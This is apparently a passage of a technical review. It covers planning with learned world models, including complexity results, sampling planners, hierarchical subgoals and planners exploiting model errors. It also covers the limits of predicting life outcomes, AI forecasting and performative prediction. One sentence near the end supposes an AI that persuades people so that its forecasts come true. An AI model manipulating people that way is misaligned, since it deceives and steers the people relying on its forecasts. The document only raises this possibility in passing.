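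## Planning with a learned model

A world model can forecast where a sequence of actions leads, but an agent also needs a way to search for good sequences and a score for comparing their outcomes. Trying every sequence quickly becomes impossible. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to test them all.

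Subgoals greatly reduce the amount of search. If a planner is given the states to pass through after 5, 10 and 15 steps, it can search each five-step segment separately, which takes 4 × 10⁵ sequences in total. If it is given only 1,000 candidate subgoals, it can search from the start and from each candidate, about 10⁸ sequences in all, and then link the segments. This method fails if no good route passes through the candidates.

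### Planning in the worst case

STRIPS is a formal language for planning problems in which a state is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it is taken, and postconditions, which are the facts it makes true or false. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that planning in this language is in general PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that the hardest problems in this class, which include STRIPS planning, take more than polynomial time.

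*Complexity Results for Planning* (Bylander, 1991) shows that planning remains PSPACE-complete even when each action has only two preconditions and two postconditions. It becomes NP-complete, which is probably easier, if actions can make facts true but never false. No plan then needs more actions than there are facts, so a computer can check a proposed plan quickly. Without this restriction, even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, for example, takes 1,048,575 moves.

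According to *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987), an agent that sees the state can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states. One method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last step and stores the best action for each state, so it never compares whole sequences. For a deterministic system with a million states, ten actions and 20 steps, it needs about 2 × 10⁸ evaluations. This bound is compatible with the results above because the number of states can be exponential in the length of the description. STRIPS, for example, can describe a million states with just 20 facts. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* confirms that when the description is very compact, computing an optimal policy in time polynomial in its length can be impossible.

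Planning is PSPACE-complete when the agent cannot see the whole state, even if the problem lists every state. The best action can depend on everything observed so far, and two possible readings per step produce about a million histories after 20 steps. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, looking only for policies with a short description puts the problem in a lower complexity class, but it is still hard in the worst case.

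Worst-case results describe the hardest cases of a problem and usually concern finding exact answers. They do not determine how hard it is to find a good enough route through an ordinary warehouse. A long plan can also be easy to produce. For example, a short program can generate all the moves for the Tower of Hanoi.

### Sampling and replanning

Most planners for latent world models use model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, and then plans again. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, give the settings of a typical planner for a simulated robot arm:

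1. Encode the current camera image and an image of the goal as latent states.
2. Draw 100 random sequences of five actions from a bell curve.
3. Run the world model on each sequence and score it by how close any of the imagined states comes to the goal.
4. Take the ten best sequences, calculate their mean and spread, and draw 100 new sequences from a bell curve with those values. Three rounds of sampling are enough.
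5. Carry out the first action of the final average, take a new image, and start again with the rest of the old plan as the first guess.

Each choice takes 1,500 predictor steps (100 sequences of five steps, three times). The search in steps 2 to 4 is called the cross-entropy method. It may not find the best sequence, and it can settle on a mediocre plan if all the first samples are poor. Gradient methods instead start from one sequence and use the predictor's derivatives to work out how to change each action. With both methods, the new image corrects the agent's estimate of where it is, so errors from one rollout do not carry over into the next.

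### Tree search and learned policies

Tree search suits games with discrete moves, where averaging two moves is meaningless. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2019, combined tree search with a learned model. One network predicted the next latent state and the reward for each move. For each latent state, another network assigned a probability to each move and estimated the total reward still to come, called the value.

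MuZero's search repeatedly followed a path through a tree of imagined moves, favouring moves with high values, high probabilities and few earlier visits. At the end of each path it added one new state, estimated its value, and used that estimate to update the average values along the path. It did this 800 times per move in chess and Go. The value estimate replaces searching further ahead. With ten actions per step, a planner that estimates values after five steps needs to consider at most 10⁵ sequences, instead of 10²⁰ for a full 20 steps. MuZero matched or exceeded the strength of AlphaZero, an earlier program whose search used the actual rules of the games.

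A third approach does most of the computation before the agent acts. Dreamer starts from recorded situations, uses a policy to choose actions inside the world model, and adjusts the policy to make actions with higher predicted returns more likely. A value network estimates the reward beyond the end of each rollout. The trained policy can then choose actions without a search. Maes and colleagues describe this approach and model predictive control as two ways to solve the same control problem. Searching at the time of action is slower, but it lets the agent pursue a new goal without training a new policy.

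### Value equivalence

MuZero's model never had to reproduce the board. Its training rewarded accurate predictions of rewards, values and moves, so it could ignore anything that had no effect on them. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues made this idea precise. A model is value-equivalent to the real system, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions v, if

E[r + γv(s′)]

is the same in both for every state and every policy in the set. Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, and γ a number that gives later rewards less weight.

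Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to state X, worth 8, or state Y, worth 2. The action is worth 5 on average. A model that always predicts a third state Z, also worth 5, predicts the wrong state every time, but it is value-equivalent for this value function. If the goal changes so that X is worth 20 and Y is worth 0, the action is worth 10 on average, and the model gives the correct value only if Z is now worth 10 too.

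A single decision requires even less accuracy. A navigation model that doubles every travel time still picks the fastest route. But more of a model's errors matter when an agent has a wider range of goals, which is why, in the theorem about general agents, transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent's choices.

### How planners exploit model errors

Planning makes a model's overestimates matter more, because a planner looks for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, and a sequence can rank highest because the model overestimates it. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will be overestimated by 3.2 units on average. With 10,000 plans, the average overestimate rises to 3.9 units.

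In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy inside a learned model of a game where the player dodges fireballs. The policy learned to exploit a fault in the model by moving in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, about as long as a player acting at random. When they made the model's predictions more random, its faults became harder to exploit. Average survival fell to 918 steps in the model but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

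A policy can discover such mistakes only if it keeps collecting real experience. Maes and colleagues trained TD-MPC2, a model that predicts rewards and values, on recordings alone. It succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts at the block-pushing task Push-T, compared with 94 per cent for LeWorldModel. They suspect, but have not established, that its planner chose actions unlike any in the recordings and that the model's predictions for those actions were wrong.

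A model's average prediction error does not show whether a planner will find such actions. Maes and colleagues found that the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped for LeWorldModel and another model. Unfamiliar images hurt planning far more. Changing the background colour in a harder version of Push-T cut LeWorldModel's success rate from 51 to 6 per cent.

### The plannable range

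Alrasheed and colleagues asked how far ahead a latent world model can guide the choice of actions. They trained predictors on top of five frozen video and image encoders and tested them on 16 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up an object. An expert program needed 16 to 53 steps for each task.

The main test compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random five-step sequences. The world model scored each sequence by how close it came to the state the expert reached some steps later. The plannable range is the greatest number of steps to that target state at which, on average, no more than 10 per cent of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. It was between five and ten steps, depending on the encoder. In recordings of real robots, it was between zero and five steps, though those steps have a different length.

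Inaccurate prediction seems to explain little of the planner's difficulty with distant targets. The researchers tested this by replacing the learned world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. With five-step rollouts, the planner then succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes when targets were five steps ahead and 41 per cent when they were twenty steps ahead. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40 per cent of episodes at twenty steps.

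The planner fails because it scores a short rollout by its distance from a target the rollout cannot reach. A gripper may have to move away from an object's final position to pick the object up, so the right actions score worse at first. Good and bad action sequences can also end up about equally far from a distant target. In the drawer-closing task, about three quarters of the random sequences scored better than the expert's when the target was twenty steps away.

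Better predictors did not solve this problem. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its forecasts but left the range at ten steps. Training it on five-step instead of one-step rollouts extended the range from five steps to ten, but training on twenty-step rollouts did not extend it further. Giving the planner ten times as many candidate sequences also did not help on three tasks where it had always failed.

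Longer rollouts during planning did help. When the rollout was as long as the distance to the target, the expert's sequence beat all 100 random ones at twenty steps. The researchers then let the best of the encoders, V-JEPA 2.1, control the simulated arm:

| Rollout | New images after each step | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | No | Image of the completed task | 23% |
| 5 steps | Yes | Image of the completed task | 30% |
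| 30 steps | No | Image of the completed task | 36% |
| 30 steps, same computation as 5 | Yes | Image of the completed task | 47% |
| 30 steps, six times the computation | Yes | Image of the completed task | 52% |
| 5 steps | Yes | Subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

Feedback raised success by 7 percentage points with short rollouts and by 16 with long ones. Feedback tells the agent where it is, but the planner must still choose a direction. Long rollouts helped less when the goal image came from a different episode, in which objects could be in other positions. In that case, they raised success from 25 to 32 per cent overall but lowered it on five of the 16 tasks.

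The planner did best, succeeding 76 per cent of the time, when it was given subgoals from an expert's solution to the same episode. This result therefore shows what the planner could do if something else found the route. The learned dynamics were still necessary, because in a related test an untrained predictor with the same kind of subgoals succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

Planning often failed even with perfect predictions and long enough rollouts. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps ahead, lengthening the rollout from five to twenty steps raised the success rate from 4 to 55 per cent with the real simulator and from 17 to 37 per cent with the learned model. The learned model did better than the simulator with five-step rollouts, probably because its planner used distance between latent states as the score, while the simulator's planner used distance between physical positions.

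The exact range of five to ten steps applies to these encoders, tasks and scores. Alrasheed and colleagues did not test models that learn their latent states together with a value function. Such a function could estimate progress towards a goal beyond the end of the rollout.

### A misleading score in Two-Room

The same problem appears in a simpler form in Two-Room, LeWorldModel's weakest environment, where the agent is a point and a wall with one door divides the rooms. For *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the model, which reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of those 100 steps away. In the same tests, the developers' trained network reached 84 per cent at 25 steps and 14 per cent at 100.

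The developers had reported about 87 per cent. Their paper's appendix describes goals 100 steps away, but the settings in their code put them 25 steps away, and only the 25-step version gives a figure close to the reported one. Singh also found four choices in the data processing and network setup that affected the result but were not in any of the published configuration files. For example, the model must receive all five actions between two images instead of just one.

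*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) attributes the drop at 100 steps to the planner's score. The planner looks only 25 steps ahead and minimises the squared distance between the imagined latent state and the goal's. This latent distance rises with true distance until about 80 units, levels off, and falls slightly beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal can improve the score. In 26 of the 37 failures, the point finished farther from the goal than it had started.

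The predictor was much better than the results suggest. Its imagined state 75 steps ahead was only 19 per cent as wrong as assuming that nothing had moved. A linear readout could also recover the point's position from the latent state almost perfectly. Singh therefore kept both networks and changed only the score, with these results for goals 100 steps away:

| What the planner minimises | Singh's network | Developers' network |
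|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between latent states | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned estimate of the number of steps | 98% | 34% |

The learned estimate came from pairs of recorded images and the number of steps between them. It is in effect a value function, since it estimates how many steps remain. It was worse than the decoded positions at measuring straight-line distance, but it took the wall into account. For pairs of points equally far apart, its estimate was about 24 per cent higher when the wall lay between them.

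The learned estimate did worse than the simple one on the developers' network. That network's imagined states differed more from encodings of real images, and the estimate became unreliable on them. Adding imagined states to the training reduced the error, but the result was still only 34 per cent. A learned score is another component whose errors a planner can exploit.

Singh's results also show that one-step accuracy is a poor guide to long-distance success. Three networks with relative prediction errors of 0.83, 0.41 and 0.12 reached 80, 14 and 26 per cent of distant goals, respectively. Singh claims that success fell as accuracy rose, but the most accurate network did better than the second most accurate. All the results come from one researcher and one environment, with 50 episodes per test and one training run per network.

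*Beyond the Next Step* (2026) gives a different diagnosis, that errors compound over one-step predictions. A model that can predict over steps of variable length raised success at 100 steps in Two-Room from 36 to 68 per cent. However, that result uses the best of three planners in each test. The 36 per cent baseline is also well above the 14 per cent Singh measured for the developers' network, so the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable. Both explanations may be partly right, since longer steps reduce compounding errors and also bring a distant goal within reach of the rollout. But Singh's experiment is a cleaner test of the cause because it left the predictor unchanged.

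### Finding subgoals

Hierarchical planners try to find subgoals automatically. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), researchers at Meta and several universities trained two predictors that share one latent space. The low-level predictor forecasts the result of each action. The high-level predictor forecasts further ahead in a single step. Its input is a macro-action, a short list of numbers that summarises a series of actions. The planner first searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal. It then takes the first latent state on that route as a subgoal and searches for ordinary actions that reach it.

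Tests of hierarchical planning on a real Franka robot arm used V-JEPA 2's action-conditioned model. Given one image of the goal, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 70 per cent of 50 trials, and did the same with a box in 60 per cent. Without the hierarchy it never succeeded, because it has to move away from the goal to pick up the object. With the hierarchy, most failures involved errors in judging depth and near misses. The high-level model's predictions were less accurate than a rollout up to one second ahead but more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds.

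Adding a second level can also make planning worse. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added one to LeWorldModel without changing the original networks. The table compares success on Push-T in the two studies, which used different models and test procedures:

| Planner | Goal 25 steps away | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, one level | 84% | 55% | 17% |
| DINO-WM, two levels | 89% | 78% | 61% |
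| LeWorldModel, one level | 94% | 53% | 18% |
| LeWorldModel, two levels, free search | 89% | 39% | 15% |
| LeWorldModel, two levels, restricted search | not given | 64% | 33% |

Caselli and colleagues traced the failure to the planner exploiting the high-level model. The squared errors of the model's first and second predictions were 0.08 and 0.22 with macro-actions from real recordings, but 0.35 and 0.01 with those the planner chose. The planner's macro-actions seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through an intermediate state that was useless as a subgoal. When the researchers supplied real intermediate states instead, success at 50 steps was 73 per cent, so the low level could follow good subgoals.

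The researchers then restricted the search to small variations on macro-actions from the training recordings, which gave the last row of the table. Fixing the whole series of subgoals at the start worked better at 50 steps, but continually revising them worked better at 75. The table shows the better method for each distance, and they picked the best settings after trying many, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

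Several newer methods restrict or replace the search for subgoals:

- *FF-JEPA* (2026) generates subgoals with a network trained on successful demonstrations and doesn't need an image of the goal.
- *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) trains a small network to supply the high-level predictor's input directly, so the planner no longer searches for macro-actions.
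- *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) searches over the random noise from which a diffusion model generates subgoals, which keeps the results plausible. Its developers acknowledge that this is slower than using a policy or a deterministic world model, and that the cost still grows with the number of dimensions of the state.

Another approach gives the model two latent spaces. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) reports that such a model succeeded on 92.5 per cent of Two-Room goals 100 steps away, compared with 48 per cent for Meta's two-level planner and 32 per cent for DINO-WM. The developers of the two-space model ran the comparison themselves. Singh's experiment achieved a similar result with a better score and no hierarchy, so success in Two-Room is weak evidence that long tasks need a hierarchy.

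### Planning with language models

A language model can plan in text by writing down steps, checking their consequences and revising them, which makes it both the search method and the world model. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview STRIPS-style block-stacking problems. It solved 98 per cent of them, but only 53 per cent when unrelated English words, such as "attack" and "feast", replaced the names of the actions and of the facts that describe a state. The renamed problems have the same solutions, so the model was relying partly on familiar wording.

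In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a conventional planning program. Renaming still reduced its success, but less than it had for earlier models. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these results may well understate what language models can do now. The prompts also stated every rule, so the problems tested planning but not whether the model had learned how the world works.

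A robot can use a world model to choose among actions generated by a vision-language-action model. The vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs actions, but does not forecast their results. Alrasheed and colleagues used one such model, π₀, to generate eight action sequences at each step, then chose the one their world model predicted would come closest to a subgoal. The success rate on the 16 tasks rose from 65 to 77 per cent, with subgoals again taken from an expert's solution. Scoring the sequences with the real simulator instead worked only slightly better. On variants of familiar tasks, success rose from 25 to 49 per cent, but on tasks with new objects or movements it rose only from 2.5 to 6 per cent, because π₀ rarely generated a sequence that would work.

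## Hidden variables, human behaviour and forecasts that alter their subject

A robot that is unsure where an object is can take another picture, but someone forecasting a child's school grades six years ahead cannot get all the missing information. Many of the events that will affect the grades have not happened yet, and nobody recorded many of those that have. A better model cannot overcome the limit this puts on accuracy. People can also react to forecasts about them, which complicates prediction further.

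### The error that remains

Suppose a forecaster knows certain facts X about each person and wants to predict a number Y. Everyone with the same X gets the same prediction, although their outcomes differ. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average outcome of everyone with that X, written E[Y | X]. For any prediction rule f, the error has two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

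Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call the first part irreducible error and the second learning error. Irreducible error is the variation among people who look identical in the data. It does not depend on f, so no change of model affects it. Learning error is the distance between the predictions and the true group averages, which more training cases or a better method can reduce. (Irreducible error is unrelated to computational irreducibility, which can make prediction costly even when nothing is hidden.)

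In an invented example, a pupil's grade is 2 + X + H, where X is 1 if the pupil read well at age nine and H is 1 if an adult helps with homework. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other, and a survey records only X. Good readers get 3 or 4, and the others get 2 or 3. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than predicting the average grade for every pupil.

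| What the forecaster uses | Irreducible error | Learning error | Total | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, but predicts 3 for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| X and few cases, predicts 2.7 and 3.3 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| X and unlimited cases, predicts 2.5 and 3.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| X and an answer about H that is right 80% of the time | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| X and H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

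Unlimited data on X still leaves half the variation unexplained. The networks that were given only part of rule 30's starting row had the same kind of limit, since their loss could not fall below one bit per hidden cell.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that this division is not fixed, because new measurements can let a model remove error that was previously irreducible. The last two rows of the table show examples. Lundberg and colleagues also define irreducible error relative to the chosen data, so a low score shows only that an outcome is hard to predict from those data.

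Recording more variables can also make learning harder. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), the preprint of the same study, gives a hypothetical example in which an expert has narrowed thousands of variables to 1,000 and ruled out interactions among three or more. That still leaves 500,500 coefficients to estimate, but long-running surveys typically follow a few thousand people at most.

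### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of how well researchers can predict individual lives used data from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The teams trained their models on the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

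The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A four-variable formula did only slightly worse. Three of the variables described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, so one team's poor technique is unlikely to explain the result. But because all the teams had the same variables and the same 2,121 training families, the scores alone don't show how much of the error was irreducible and how much was learning error.

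To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, had been much higher or lower than the best model predicted. The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error:

- Some events came after the last measurement. Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 and got 1.75. He attended an online school, and during the term in question he worked in the basement, where he often played video games.
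- Some facts existed at the time but were not in the survey. Lola got 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents had provided an address that let her attend a better one.
- Some answers were too coarse. Hennessey had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. She got 1.25 instead of 2.71.

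These stories do not measure how much error each source causes. After a surprising result, an interviewer can usually find some event that seems to explain it. The researchers reduced this risk by not telling the lead interviewer the predicted or actual grades. They did not find a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, which suggests that the missing information differs from family to family.

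### Hundreds of outcomes and millions of people

Because the six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues used the same study to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026). They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average.

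They also compared each selected model with a formula that used a single, automatically chosen variable. The median gain in R² was only 0.01. Height was an apparent exception: the selected model had an R² of 0.62, against 0.33 for a formula that used only the child's sex. Adding height at age nine to that formula closed the gap, because tall children tend to become tall teenagers.

Scores that combine several survey answers were somewhat easier to predict than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because random variation in individual answers partly cancels in a combined score. Their study used standard machine-learning methods and data from about 2,100 families, so it does not establish whether much larger datasets or newer models would do better.

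*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset contained official records on the whole population, with about four million people for training. The other was a detailed survey with known outcomes for only 987 people in the training set.

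The competition scored predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted parents who had a child and the share of actual parents whom the model correctly predicted. F1 is 1 only if both shares are 100 per cent.

| Prediction method | F1, official records | F1, survey |
|---|---|---|
| Formula using age, sex, education, partner and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intention to have a child | not available | 0.64 |
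| Transformer trained on sequences of life events | 0.57 | not tested |
| Language model trained further on life histories | 0.57 | not tested |
| Best model, built from decision trees | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The best model using official records identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, but 45 per cent of the people it predicted would have one did not. Adding training data beyond about 100,000 people hardly helped. In the survey, predictions based only on whether and when people said they intended to have a child scored higher than any model using four million people's records.

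The two columns are not directly comparable, because 22 per cent of the survey sample had a child, compared with 15 per cent of the population. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey to match, its best score fell to 0.63, and most of its apparent advantage disappeared. But on the same group of people, the survey model still had a lower squared error than the model based on official records, so people know something about themselves that the records lack.

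To estimate the ceiling, the researchers simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, intention and chance. Chance determined the month of conception, whether the pregnancy survived, and whether contraception failed. A formula given the other three variables still made errors. The simulated people never changed their minds or separated, so the real ceiling is probably lower. But medical data might predict some of what the simulation treats as chance. The gap between the best models and the estimated ceiling is therefore only a rough guide to how much the models could improve.

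In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) address the problem of small samples by writing each life event as text and training a 24-billion-parameter language model on the resulting histories. The model already has general knowledge about how lives tend to go, which could reduce learning error, but it cannot supply an unrecorded fact about a particular family.

### Averages and simulated respondents

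Predicting a group's average is much easier than predicting results for its individual members. In the invented school, the best forecast from X alone is wrong by half a grade for every pupil. For the average grade of 1,000 pupils with known reading scores, the typical error is only about 0.016, because homework help varies independently from pupil to pupil and its effects largely cancel. The effects of something that hit everyone at once, such as a pandemic that closed every school, would not cancel.

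Language models that imitate survey respondents show a similar difference between groups and individuals. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, though it tended to overestimate their size. The model did about as well on unpublished experiments, which it could not have memorised.

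Results for individuals are weaker, though they vary widely between studies. In another 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people from their earlier answers to hundreds of questions. Across 164 new outcomes in 19 studies, the correlation between the twins and the people averaged only about 0.2.

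Much of this difference probably comes from the measures. If 80 per cent of people give the same answer to a question, a program that always gives that answer is right 80 per cent of the time but cannot distinguish one person from another. In Park's study, a model given only demographic facts already scored 71 per cent on the same scale. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's, and detailed personal data did not much improve their predictions of population averages. Simulated respondents may therefore help a researcher choose which experiments to run, but they are a poor substitute for asking a particular person. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

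### Forecasting events

Language models have improved fastest at forecasting public events. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, still ranked people ahead of AI. It projected that AI systems could overtake its community of users by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who forecast events such as whether a US state or EU country would restrict building data centres. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, on its ForecastBench test.

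The main advantage of AI forecasters over people is the speed and amount of their research, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In half an hour, a language model can do research and analysis that would take the author a week. For one question, an AI forecaster read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Wider reading reduces irreducible error, as defined above, by adding facts that other forecasters lack. The author works with an AI forecasting company, but cautions that tournament results are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

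Winning also does not show how close a forecaster is to the limit. If the available information gives an event a 70 per cent chance, even a perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A ranking shows who came closest to that limit but not what the limit is. Profits are even weaker evidence. Hindustan Times reports that one developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months, but people hear about such cases because the gains were unusual.

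A conditional question asks, for example, how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may not help someone choose an action. If voters tend to change the government when a crash is already likely, crashes will follow changes of government without being caused by them.

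### When people react to a forecast

A public forecast can change the outcome it describes. For example, a poll that shows one candidate far ahead may persuade some of her supporters to stay at home. Correcting the forecast for people's reaction would change the reaction, but in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a forecast can still be right.

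Let p be the published forecast of the candidate's vote share, and r(p) the share she gets after people have seen it. The forecast is correct if r(p) = p. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so r(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If r has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, so at least one correct public forecast exists.

Suppose she would get 60 per cent if a poll showed a tie, and loses half a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50. Then

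r(p) = 0.60 − 0.5(p − 0.50)

Suppose a candidate gets 55 per cent of the vote if a pollster publishes a forecast of 60 per cent, and 57.5 per cent if he publishes 55. The correct public forecast is about 56.7 per cent, because that is also what she gets when he publishes it.

The proof does not give the pollster a way to find this number. He has to know how voters react, and past elections may not show that. The condition about jumps also matters. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app forecasts a traffic jam and crowd onto it whenever the app forecasts clear traffic. Neither forecast can be correct. The app could instead publish the probability of a jam. If the actual chance of a jam fell smoothly as the published probability rose, some published probability would be correct.

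More than one forecast can also be correct. If customers withdraw their money only when they expect a bank to fail, a forecast of failure and a forecast of survival can each come true. Accuracy is then no basis for choosing between them, even though customers would strongly prefer the bank to survive.

### Performative prediction

Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended this argument to machine learning in 2020, under the name performative prediction. In their setting, using a model changes the data it must later predict. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest error of all models on the data that result from its use. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that result from that model's own use.

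Take a bank that predicts the same default risk θ for a group of similar borrowers and charges more interest when θ is higher. The extra cost makes some of them default, so the actual default rate is

r(θ) = 0.1 + 0.5θ

The bank first trains its model on records from loans without a risk charge, in which 10 per cent of borrowers defaulted. It predicts 10 per cent, but 15 per cent default. It retrains on the new records and predicts 15 per cent, but 17.5 per cent default. Each round halves the distance to 20 per cent, where the prediction is correct and retraining changes nothing. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function meets certain conditions.

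The stable prediction is accurate on average, but twice as many borrowers now default as without the charge. It does not even have the lowest squared error. Scoring each borrower as 1 for default and 0 for repayment, the expected error is

r(1 − r) + (r − θ)² = 0.1 + 0.3θ

which is 0.16 at the stable prediction of 20 per cent. If the bank predicts zero risk for everyone, the error falls to 0.10. That prediction is wrong about the default rate, but it leads to fewer defaults and so to less variation.

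*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape the social outcomes it predicts and still meet a demanding standard of calibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match actual frequencies. It also proves that such a model can have the highest possible error. As an extreme case, suppose the chance of an event always equals the published probability. Every forecast is then calibrated, but a forecast of 50 per cent makes the event as uncertain as it can be.

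*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the prediction as one cause of the outcome. The bank could measure that effect by charging similar borrowers different rates. Records from a single pricing rule may not separate the effect of the rate from the borrowers' original risk. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to any search for an equilibrium and argues that institutions should stay continuously involved. The bank example supports part of this objection, because a stable model can accurately predict harm that it helps to cause.

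The same paper cites research that found the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, thinks AI forecasts are probably already having "a small impact" on markets because customers use them for trading, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. He sells such forecasts, and the article gives no measurement of the effect. An AI that could also persuade people could more directly make its forecasts come true.

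### Predicting a universe from inside it

A forecaster is part of the world it predicts. Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007, published in a journal in 2008) uses this fact to prove that no device inside a universe can be guaranteed to predict everything in it. The result does not depend on chaos, quantum randomness or limited computing power.

Wolpert represents a device by two functions of u, the whole history of the universe. X(u) is the device's set-up, including the question, and Y(u) is its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no. The device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about the quantity's value, some set-up gives the right answer in every possible history that contains it.

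No device can correctly answer whether the opposite of its own answer, −Y(u), equals +1, because it would have to answer yes exactly when its answer is no. For example, suppose a computer answers yes by turning on a lamp at noon and no by leaving it off. If it is asked whether the lamp will be off at noon, either answer will be wrong.

Two devices cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly if any set-up of one can occur with any set-up of the other. If someone sets the first to predict the second's yes-or-no answer, and the second to predict the opposite of the first's answer, at least one must be wrong.

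Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, "in a limited sense", to claim that sufficient knowledge of the present would make the whole future predictable. His earlier *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* reaches the related conclusion that no computer can correctly predict every aspect of every physical system's behaviour before it happens.

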